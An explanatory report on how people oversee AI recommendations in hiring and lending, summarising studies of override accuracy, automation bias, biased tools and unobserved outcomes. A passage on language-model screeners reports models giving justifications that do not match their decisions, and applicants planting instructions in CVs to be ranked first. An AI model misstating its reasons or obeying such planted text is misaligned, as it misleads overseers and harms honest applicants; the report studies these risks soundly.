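She does best when she catches the fewest errors. An employer who saw 105 errors and told her to be more sceptical would make matters worse, even though the override log would look better. Laws that focus on automation bias risk the same result, because an on-screen warning may make her more suspicious without making her better at spotting errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that measures against automation bias could lead overseers to discount AI outputs too heavily, and that Article 14 may even give providers an incentive to encourage this. The harm would fall on the deployer and the people it decides about.

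*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for how strong the evidence in a single file should be before she overrides the tool. If all errors matter equally, the best threshold is (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is the same 9 or 49 as before. Suppose the office manager notices that a CV has an unusual layout, and that such layouts occur in 20% of the files the tool scores wrongly and 10% of those it scores correctly. This clue is only twice as common among the errors, and she would need one that is at least nine times as common. The hotel job with the Portuguese title might well meet that threshold. With the 2% tool, the fairly skilled overseer's best policy would be to override less than once in every 1,000 recommendations, which would prevent about a tenth of an error. She would need better evidence to become useful again.

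Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, list three requirements for it: the relevant information must be available to the overseer, she must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. She can see the hotel job only if she opens the file, and she can't see the deduction for career breaks at all. Her sensitivity to pattern-level errors like that deduction is therefore close to zero, however conscientious she is.

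*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that a tool can shift a person's threshold without a visible change in their results. In the experiment, 290 people in the UK, recruited online and without special expertise, judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Participants who saw recommendations from a language model that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people working alone, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds did not differ. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, which is a strong claim to base on a word puzzle with lay participants. The experiment also tested whether people could detect a theme, not an error by the AI, so it bears only indirectly on how readily people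 override.

### Errors with different costs, and disputes about values

The calculations so far assume that an uncorrected error and a mistaken override do equal harm. Suppose instead that most of a hiring tool's errors reject good applicants, while most mistaken overrides let through weak ones who will be rejected at interview. If an uncorrected error then does twice as much harm as a mistaken override, the required ratio halves, from 9 to 4.5, and the fairly skilled overseer, with her ratio of 8, becomes worth having. Her 60 uncorrected errors and 45 mistaken overrides add up to 165 units of harm, against 200 with no overseer. If a mistaken override did twice as much harm as an uncorrected error, she would look considerably worse than she did when the two were weighted equally.

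Some decisions logged as errors reflect disagreements about what the decision is for. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses how the outcomes in data often stand in for what people care about, and how a model's target can leave out things that matter to the person deciding. For example, the heating company's tool might predict who will stay for a year, and the office manager might pass over its top-ranked candidate for someone who is good with angry customers. If that person leaves after ten months, the data will count her choice as a mistake, even though she may have made the better hire.

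Fairness raises the same difficulty, so Langer and colleagues hold that one has to choose a standard before anyone can detect unfairness. In their hiring example, which Laux and Ruschemeier retell, a provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool then picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's own standard. The firm may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. Such a rule can also work badly when there are few places. With seven places and ten applicants of each sex, the most even split is four to three, so no possible shortlist passes.

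### The outcomes that nobody sees

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as an error, the decision itself often prevents anyone from learning whether it was wrong. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem while advising a microlending company. D'Amour wanted to know how an AI system would have done on applications that loan officers had already decided. Approved loans had repayment records to check the system against, but refused applications had none because no loan was made.

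| | Tool recommends approval | Tool recommends refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Clerk approves** | Follows the tool; repayment visible | Overrides; repayment visible |
| **Clerk refuses** | Overrides; outcome never visible | Follows the tool; outcome never visible |

A lender can therefore check the overrides that led to a loan but not those that led to a refusal. It cannot work out *h*, *f* or even *e*, because when the clerk follows a wrong recommendation to refuse, nothing shows that it was wrong. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this problem. The errors the lender can see are loans that default, and D'Amour notes that these mostly cost the lender money, while wrongful refusals mostly harm the applicant.

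In hiring, the overseer may never look closely at the low scorers. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who concentrates on candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. She might override many green recommendations, and so have a respectable override rate, without anyone finding out how many suitable candidates were marked red.

One remedy is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded details. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under an assumption of this kind, but only partial ones when the decision-maker has information that the data lack. A loan clerk is useful as an overseer largely because she has such information, for instance from talking to the applicant. Without the assumption, the range of possible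 answers can be wide. If she refuses 50 people the tool would have approved, anywhere from none to all 50 of those overrides could be errors.

A randomised trial can recover some of the missing information about refused applicants. Suppose a lender shows its clerks the tool's recommendation for a random 1,000 applications and withholds it for another 1,000. With the recommendation, 650 borrowers repay and 50 default; without it, 620 repay and 60 default. Nobody knows how many applicants in either group would have repaid if given a loan, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both. So the clerks wrongly refused about 30 fewer people when they saw the recommendation, and also made 10 fewer bad loans.

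Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and applied it to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The overseers were judges, who are experts in the decision, and the tool was a points-based risk score built from age and criminal history. Judges departed from the tool's recommendation in 24.5% of cases when they saw it, and their decisions differed from it in 30.1% of cases when they did not, so showing it increased agreement only modestly. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judges' error rate. However, the tool alone would have made more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, so the judges' frequent overrides improved on its recommendations.

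A firm that cannot observe real errors can plant some. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. An overseer who catches 8 of 20 planted errors has an *h* of about 40% for errors of that kind, and the overseer's responses to correct recommendations in the same test give an estimate of *f*. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, favour combining checklists with direct tests that record whether overseers detect a system's errors and override them accurately. They warn that such tests demand time and expertise in research methods, and that uncertainty about compliance may especially burden small businesses. A planted-error test also covers only the errors that its designer thought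 of. A firm can easily plant a misread job title in one file, but it would have to alter a whole batch of scores to test for the career-break deduction.

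## What do managers and recruiters do with AI hiring recommendations?

A company that fills one or two posts a year makes too few hires to evaluate its office manager's overrides, but it can look at how other people have handled AI hiring recommendations. Studies have covered HR recruiters at large employers, freelance recruiters, recruiters at a job portal, and members of the public who acted as employers for half an hour. Participants rejected some recommendations that were right and accepted some that were wrong or biased.

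### Overruling a test that works

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and reactions to situations at work. The questionnaire's provider had compared earlier workers' answers with their later performance, and its algorithm gave each new applicant a colour: green for high potential (48% of applicants), yellow for moderate (32%) or red for low (20%). The overseers were 445 HR managers, who recruited workers but generally didn't supervise them afterwards. Their employers encouraged them to use the colours but let them hire whomever they preferred.

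The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. This mattered because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for location, hiring date and local unemployment. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. Firms that buy such a test probably expect to benefit from it, so others might gain less.

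The researchers then counted exceptions. A manager made one whenever she hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired. Suppose four greens and two yellows apply for two posts, and she hires one green and one yellow. Three greens went unhired while the yellow was hired, so she made three exceptions. If she had hired both yellows, she would have made eight, the maximum, so her exception rate is three-eighths, or 37.5%. Dividing by the maximum keeps a manager from looking stubborn just because few greens applied. The average exception rate was 22%, which doesn't mean that managers overrode 22% of recommendations.

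Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) went with stays about 6% shorter. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about a quarter at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher. A manager might make exceptions because she learned something in the interview that the questionnaire missed, or because she is biased or wrong. These results suggest that better information was not the main reason, since it should have led to better hires.

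Nobody can see how rejected applicants would have done, but Hoffman and colleagues also partly got around this problem by tracking applicants whom a manager passed over and who got the same kind of job there in a later month. Greens who were initially passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. The researchers could also check output per hour at six of the firms, and they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

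The study did not randomly assign how much freedom managers had. Its data also show hires but not job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green one had turned the job down counts as an exception. The result held in cases with at least as many green applicants as posts, which makes refusals a less likely explanation, though they could still play a part. And because every manager was free to ignore the colours, the study can't show what would have happened if the firms had banned exceptions. Some exceptions were probably sound, even though the managers who made many of them did worse on average.

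The firms hired 19% of applicants and nearly half scored green, so a manager who never made an exception could usually fill every post with greens and still use her own judgement to choose among them. The heating company's office manager has less room with a ranking from 1 to 60, because any change to the top six goes against it. She also differs from these HR managers in ways that may help her, since she will work near the person she hires and the job involves more than one simple task. Hoffman and colleagues say that a manager's private impressions may be worth more in complex jobs. Their result is a serious warning to anyone who overrules a test that the provider has checked against performance in the same job, but it applies less to a general-purpose score whose accuracy in that job nobody has measured.

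### Recruiters who knew how accurate the AI was

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua ran an experiment in which the right answer to every case was known. The overseers were 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year of HR experience, and each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, and told the recruiters to judge only mathematical ability. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

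Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a benchmark that was almost always right. The two imperfect AIs were prediction models that software engineers had built from the same survey. Recruiters with an AI knew its accuracy, and everyone practised on 12 applications with feedback before reviewing the 32 that counted.

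| AI that recruiters had | Recommendations they followed | Their correct decisions | AI's correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | – |
| Weaker | 53% | 75% | 75% |
| Better | 74% | 74% | 85% |
| Near-perfect | 85% | 85% | over 99% |

*Approximate shares, worked out from Dell'Acqua's regression estimates.*

The last row is the clearest example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. These recruiters had read that the AI was right in more than 99% of cases and had practised with it, but they still overrode about 15% of its recommendations. Almost all of those overrides were wrong.

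Of every 100 recommendations the better AI gave recruiters, 15 were wrong. The recruiters overrode about 26 and ended up with about 26 errors, so roughly 8 overrides must have been correct and 18 mistaken. They caught about half of the AI's errors but also rejected about 22% of its right answers. They were 2.4 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but with an AI that is wrong 15% of the time, they needed a ratio of 5.7 to do as well as accepting every recommendation.

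The same calculation for the weaker AI gives about 24 correct overrides and 23 mistaken ones. That would mean recruiters caught nearly all of the AI's 25 errors, which is hard to believe of people who scored 72% on their own. The published averages are probably not fully consistent with each other, so these splits are best treated as rough estimates.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) concludes that firms should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right for this task, but the recruiters were judging a single ability that a test can measure, and they did so without interviewing the candidates or knowing the workplace. A person who has to find someone good with angry customers has more to add, though she also has no test score to check her judgment against.

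### Can better AI make people careless?

The title of Dell'Acqua's paper refers to drivers who stop watching the road because the car drives itself so well. A simple mathematical model shows why an overseer might likewise stop checking an AI's hiring recommendations. Suppose that checking a file properly always gives her the right answer but takes some effort, *C*, measured on the same scale as the chance of being right. The AI's signal gives her an estimate of the chance that the applicant is good. If *C* is 10% and the estimate is 95%, accepting the applicant unchecked carries a 5% risk of error, which is less than *C*, so she doesn't check. She opens the file only when the estimate is between 10% and 90%.

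A more precise AI pushes more of a recruiter's estimates towards 0% or 100%, so she opens fewer files and misses the errors in those she leaves unopened. A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions overall when it falls between a useless one, which would make her check every file, and a perfect one, which would need no checking.

The result depends on the assumption that a check always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua calls this a simplification and expects the same tension in a more realistic model. But recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so extra checking could improve decisions much less in the experiment than in the theory.

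The experiment partly supports the theory. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, about 19 with the better AI, and about 30 with the weaker AI. The number of sections they clicked open did not differ significantly. Recruiters with the better AI were therefore hardly less diligent than those with no AI, and the result is more accurately described as the weaker AI making recruiters more attentive than as the better AI making them careless.

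Recruiters with the weaker AI were about one percentage point more accurate on the yes/no decision than those with the better AI, a gap that chance could easily produce. The difference between the groups approached or just reached statistical significance only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Dell'Acqua had preregistered both measures.

Popular accounts are more confident. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, which still cites the study as a 2022 working paper, calls the results "clear and striking". Collins quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that says recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than even those with no AI. The figures don't support that, since recruiters with high-quality AI were right 74% of the time and those with no AI were right 72% of the time.

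Collins also points out that one group read that the better AI had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that the weaker AI had been performing "well" and had made "some". It is therefore impossible to tell whether recruiters reacted to the percentages or to the wording. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time and effort.

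The weaker AI raised the accuracy of very experienced recruiters by about three percentage points and barely changed that of the others. With the near-perfect AI, the less experienced recruiters gained about 17 points and the more experienced about 11, apparently because experienced recruiters were more willing to trust their own judgment. These subgroups are small, so the numbers are uncertain. An office manager who hires once a year resembles the less experienced recruiters, who had little to add to the weaker AI's recommendations and the most to gain from following the near-perfect AI's.

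This is not a reason for a small firm to buy a worse tool, because recruiters with the weaker AI were about as accurate as that AI alone and much less accurate than the better AI would have been alone.

### Copying a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied what happens when the recommendations favour one race. Their overseers were 528 adults in the United States, recruited online and paid $8.65 each. They weren't professional recruiters, though the most common answer was that they had a little experience of hiring or managing people. In experience, they are the closest match to generalist staff in any of these studies. The jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

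Each screen showed five résumés, all from men. Two applicants were white, two were equally qualified and Black, Hispanic or Asian, and one was plainly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The analysis excluded the 15% of trials in which someone picked the unsuitable applicant, so every remaining selection had either a white or a non-white majority.

The researchers set the recommendations themselves instead of running an AI tool. They used three real language models to decide how strong a "moderate" bias should be. They also reversed that bias and added severe versions in which the simulated tool recommended only one group. The method came from an earlier audit by the same team, which found that language models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time, according to the University of Washington. The results below are for high-paid jobs.

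| Bias in the recommendations | Recommendations favouring white applicants | Participants choosing mostly white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 49% |
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe, towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate, against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

When the tool was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the tool's. When the bias was severe, they resisted a little but still went along with it about 85% of the time for low-paid jobs. According to HR Dive, Wilson concluded that people readily went along with the tool's bias unless it was glaring.

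The four suitable applicants were equally good, so no single choice was wrong, and following a recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie. The participants' choices therefore don't show that they couldn't think for themselves. The error was in the pattern across many choices. Each participant saw a moderately biased tool only once and couldn't know that it would favour the same group over hundreds of vacancies. Only severe bias could be noticed from a single screen. Having to choose three applicants also magnified small influences, because anyone who accepted two recommended white applicants had a white majority whatever the third choice was. The experiment shows how easily bias passes through a human check when applicants are close, but not that people would follow a biased tool when another applicant is clearly better.

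Scepticism about the tool had a limited effect on whether participants followed it. Those who rated its recommendations as poor still shifted heavily towards non-white applicants for high-paid jobs when it recommended only them. Reported hiring experience made no detectable difference, although that part of the analysis was exploratory.

About half the participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times in a sorting task to measure how strongly a person links two ideas, in this case race and social status. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could raise the selection of applicants who don't fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. The evidence for this is thin. The order of the tasks and the status of the job had a significant joint effect, but none of the direct comparisons between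 groups was significant, and people's scores on the test didn't predict their choices. The effect was also related to the type of job, not the AI's advice, so it doesn't show that anyone became better at noticing a biased recommendation.

### Searching beyond the list

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can look for candidates beyond those shown on the screen, unlike participants in the Washington experiment. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that these recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

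For each vacancy, a recruiter typically contacts 15 to 25 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. A model first compares the text of the job advert with each CV and lists 100 candidates. The recruiter can work through that list and then search by keyword, or go straight to searching. Recruiters went straight to searching for 37% of vacancies. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

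Kaya and Bogers measured balance by dividing women's chance of being contacted by men's. A score of 1 means equal chances, and anything lower means women are less likely than men to be contacted.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI list, with no human check | 0.70 |
| Recruiter skipped the list and searched | 0.81 |
| Recruiter used the list and then searched | 0.85 |
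| – candidates taken from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who chose from the AI's list picked a more balanced group of candidates than the list itself, but a slightly less balanced one than recruiters who ignored the list. The searches that the first group did afterwards raised its combined figure. Kaya and Bogers think that seeing the list first improved those searches, though they can't say how.

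The kinds of vacancy involved may explain much of the advantage, because recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the job looked to fill. Before recruiters chose anyone, the top of the AI's list had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where they used the list and about 0.68 where they didn't, though the second figure is a rough calculation from the averages. That difference of 0.03 is most of the 0.04 gap between recruiters who used the list and those who didn't. A comparison within the same vacancies is more reliable, and it shows the ratio rising from 0.71 for the top of the AI's list to 0.79 for the candidates recruiters chose from it.

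A balanced ratio also doesn't establish accuracy, because Jobindex doesn't learn who gets hired and the ratio compares women and men across the whole database, whatever their qualifications. The ratio ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care, so a fairly balanced average can hide large imbalances in both directions. Kaya and Bogers also had to infer many people's gender from their first names.

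When recruiters searched without the list, the ratio was 0.69 among the candidates who appeared on their screens and 0.81 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention leads to fairer choices, which would be encouraging for a conscientious overseer. Another possible explanation is that the women who reached the screen were better matches. These were also full-time recruiters with a search engine and a large database. The office manager's equivalent would be to open files from the lower half of her ranking.

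### What language models change

The older tools in these studies are simple by the standards of late 2026. The colour test scored a questionnaire, and Dell'Acqua's models gave a yes or no with a known accuracy. A current product may use a language model to read the whole CV, write a paragraph of reasons and interview the applicant. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes software agents that look for candidates and can contact them.

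Written reasons should make an overseer's job easier only if they describe how the tool reached its score. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found that the models' decisions often diverged from their stated justifications. If the heating company's tool works like that, "strong customer-facing experience" may be true of the applicant but have little to do with the score of 84 beside it. The office manager could confirm the reason against the CV and still not know why the tool gave that score.

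Roy and colleagues also tested whether the models would follow instructions from someone with no authority to change the screening rules. For instance, an applicant might write in a CV that the model should rank it first, a risk that doesn't arise with a fixed questionnaire. Explicit permission rules and a clear separation between CV text and instructions reduced the problem, but their effect varied with the model and the setting.

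Language-model tools can also be useful. *Better Together* (2025) reports two field experiments in which finalists chosen with information from an AI interview passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. This suggests that an AI interview can pick up things a résumé leaves out. But the experiments compared two ways of drawing up a shortlist, so the results don't show how often a person disagreed with the AI, or who was right when they did.

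*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* explains that if an early screening step drops a qualified candidate, no later step can bring that person back. The review lists "decorative approval" as one way the handover to a human can fail. None of the work it examined establishes that AI can safely make the final employment decision alone.

There seems to be no field study of language-model screening in which the overseers are hiring managers rather than recruiters. The nearest substitutes are the Washington participants and the HR and bank staff in a European Commission experiment, which belongs with the evidence on lending.

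### The same people make both mistakes

Dell'Acqua's results suggest that an employer can't simply find out whether its overseers trust machines too much or too little and correct for it. For every 100 recommendations from the better AI, recruiters accepted about 7 that were wrong and rejected about 18 that were right. Telling them to trust the AI more would have led them to accept more of its correct recommendations but also more of its wrong ones, and telling them to trust it less would have done the reverse. With that AI, more trust would have been the better advice, but only because it was right so often.

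The HR managers who overruled a useful test had their own interviews and impressions to draw on, while the Washington participants who copied a biased tool had four minutes to choose among equally good applicants. It seems plausible that people override a recommendation when they have their own view, sound or not, and follow it when they don't, although no study here tested that directly.

If so, the office manager will follow the tool for some of the 60 applicants and overrule it for others. She will probably follow it on the 45 files she never opens, where she would not notice a deduction for career breaks. She will overrule it for some of the few people she has formed an impression of, and the experience of the 445 HR managers suggests that her confidence in those cases may be a poor guide.

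## What happens when lending staff can overrule a credit recommendation?

Lenders can check some of their overseers' decisions more easily than employers can, because every loan they grant leaves a repayment record. They also often know things about a borrower that aren't in any database. The fullest experiment on lending staff gave them neither advantage. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran it with bank and HR professionals on nearly identical tasks, so it also adds to the evidence on hiring.

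### Twelve pairs of applicants

The applicants in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) were real people. In February 2023, 528 adults in Italy and Germany did two short tasks. In the first, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could. In the second, they imagined a loan of 100 points that grew to 300 and decided how much they would repay, from nothing to the full 300. On average, they completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

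That summer, 705 bank professionals and 706 HR professionals in the same two countries each saw 12 pairs of these applicants. The bank staff chose one person from each pair to lend to, and the HR staff chose one to hire. Both groups saw each applicant's gender, age band, nationality, education, income and "interview score", which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence.

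The choices involved small amounts of real money. A bank professional received whatever one of the chosen borrowers repaid, converted at €4.30 per 100 points. An HR professional received four points for every sum that a chosen worker got right, minus a wage of 100 points. Applicants earned money from the tasks only if someone chose them.

The researchers trained four models on the 528 applicants, two for each task, to predict whether an applicant would finish in the top 30%. All four were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The "generic" models used all six characteristics, while the "fair" ones left out gender and nationality. The generic models were right about 91% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, compared with 70% for a model that always predicted no. Both generic models strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans.

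About a third of the professionals worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. Those with a model saw an overall grade for each applicant, from a double minus to a double plus, and a similar grade beside each characteristic. The grades for characteristics came from LIME, a technique that estimates how far each input pushed a prediction up or down. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The office manager at the heating company is unlikely to get such a clear warning.

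### Did they follow the advice?

The Commission's public summaries seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Ten months later, the Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) said they were "just as likely to follow advice" whether or not the AI was fair, which is easy to read as meaning that they generally followed it.

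The results support the first summary. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the strongest advice it gave, participants chose the higher-graded person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People would get the same result if they followed the model in one case out of ten and tossed a coin in the other nine. The second summary is accurate as a comparison between the two kinds of AI, since participants followed both to the same small extent.

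| | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI's own choices | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI's own choices | 119.8 | 64.8 |

*Average results of the applicants chosen, from Gaudeul and colleagues.*

Professionals working alone did no better than random choice, and seeing a model on the screen didn't help them. The last row probably overstates the generic AI's performance, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same applicants. The stakes were also low, since following the generic AI every time would have earned a bank professional about 43 cents more and an HR professional about 84 cents.

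*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper on the same experiment, calls this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The numbers fit that description, but the participants never learned how their own choices or the model's had turned out, so they had little reason to prefer its judgement to their own.

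Participants who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations than those who didn't. Participants also rated the fair and generic models as equally fair, although they had read which one they were using. If an owner asks a clerk how much she relies on the credit score, the clerk may therefore give a sincere answer that is unrelated to her decisions.

### Bias from advice that people ignored

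Overriding a biased tool nearly half the time might seem to offer good protection against its bias. In this experiment it didn't.

Without AI, participants slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when a woman and a man were otherwise alike. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared. With the generic AI, choices also moved towards men. The researchers' conference paper describes this result as discrimination against women, but the main analysis in their longer report describes it as a reduction in the existing bias against men. The evidence for the shift is stronger than the evidence that women ended up worse off overall.

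The nationality result is clearer. The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the change was largest among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when working alone. German participants remained biased against Italians when they used the fair AI.

Advice that people mostly ignore can still have this effect because it always pushes in the same direction. Participants' other reasons for preferring an applicant varied from pair to pair and partly cancelled out, but the plus sign beside "German" appeared every time. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the nationality grades influenced choices even after they allowed for the applicants' characteristics and overall grades. The explanation meant to expose the model's bias seems to have helped pass it on. This is a pattern-level error, which a participant looking back over 12 choices would have had little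 chance of noticing.

Participants also had their own preferences. Those who said before seeing any applicants that they favoured Italians or women chose them more often. Both publications conclude that people overrode the AI partly to suit these preferences and followed it more readily when it agreed with them, which is known as selective adherence. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because preferences had about the same influence with a fair AI, a generic AI or none, as one would expect if people made up their own minds and paid little attention to the AI's advice.

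The same result also counts against the worry that an accurate, unbiased tool could make discrimination more effective. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent sign of it. In theory, it could arise if a manager hires a man unless a woman is at least two points better. If the woman's true score is 7 and the man's is 6, a manager working alone might misjudge the gap as three points and hire her. With the exact scores, the manager would see a one-point gap and hire him.

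### The company's interest

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals. Most saw themselves as representing their employer. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it matched company strategy. One asked whose perspective they should take, adding, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

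This matters for any law that relies on the overseer to protect applicants. An employee may notice a bias and have the formal authority to correct it, but still not see that as part of the job. In a firm of 20 people, the owner's view of the job will probably reach the overseer more directly than any policy document.

Several interviewees also thought they could weigh an applicant's characteristics in combination while the AI only added them up, but random forests do take combinations into account. The researchers suspect that their display caused the misunderstanding, because LIME reduces a complicated model to a list of pluses and minuses.

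These people were not generalist staff. According to the conference paper, 88% worked in companies with more than 50 employees and 55% often used decision support systems. Only 28 of the 1,411 came from firms with fewer than 10 people. One interviewee worked in a family company of three, but the analysis compares participants by sector, country and gender, not by firm size.

Their professional experience was also of little use, because a banker has no special insight into who will return points in an online game. The model also had all the information the banker had. The experiment therefore shows how people override a model when they have nothing to add, whereas real lending staff sometimes have relevant knowledge the model lacks.

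### Suppliers with a slider

A wholesaler that delivers boilers to the heating company and lets it pay in 30 days is a lender, and this kind of lending is called trade credit. The person who sets the credit limit may know the customer well. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested in *Machine + Man* whether such knowledge improves on a machine's recommendation.

The experiment involved Credit2B, a company that collects payment data from suppliers and sells them credit scores. Its neural network predicted whether each business customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers also had a slider for moving the limit up or down. Their instructions were to use it for their "expertise and private information". Neither group knew about the experiment.

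Suppliers given the slider chose limits further from the recommendations than the others did. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total. Over the following three months, their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores nevertheless improved more than those of the control group's customers. Sutherland (2021) discusses the experiment in *Technology is changing lending* and likewise describes larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders.

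Credit risk improved only for customers that were private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies, or for private ones with a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. Costello and colleagues conclude that human judgment helps where the model has very little information, and that models had already begun to use information that once only a supplier would have had.

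A supplier can learn about a customer from visits, conversations and changes in its orders. The researchers couldn't observe that knowledge directly, but suppliers were more likely to have written comments about the customers whose recommendations they later departed from the most. Not all of this information was strong evidence; for example, one customer promised to pay eventually because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

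When several suppliers were competing for a customer, those given discretion through the slider took on worse credit risks and won more orders. Judged only by late payments, those overrides would look like mistakes, but the supplier may have knowingly accepted the risk to win the business.

The experiment compared suppliers that had more discretion with suppliers that had less, rather than people with a machine. Even suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommended limit, and actual credit differed from it by 62% on average. The suppliers were also much larger than small shops, with more than 7,000 customers each on average, and the people using the scores typically worked in risk management. A clerk at a small firm may have their local knowledge without their specialist expertise.

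### Loan officers who talk to the borrower

A newer study covers loans approved in 2024 by a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners. The company's AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the colleague who took the application, and makes the final decision.

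*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers did better in 52% of cases, but on average they earned less than the AI's terms would have, by an estimated 0.5% of the amount lent. The AI had advised refusing 61% of the loans they approved, but the company had brought people back because its AI was turning away too many applicants after regulators capped interest rates.

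Results varied widely around the average, and Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments to investigate why. Officers did better when they recorded soft information, meaning relevant facts that are hard to quantify. Examples include the state of the borrower's supply chain, whether relatives would help with repayment, and the story behind a lawsuit. This information was most valuable when officers overrode a recommendation to refuse credit.

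Officers did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower or to the colleague who brought in the application, and when they were behind on their targets. They also did worse with borrowers from unfamiliar industries, during the busiest hours and in the half-hour before dinner. Complexity and fatigue together explained more of the variation than personal connections and targets did, and more than soft information did.

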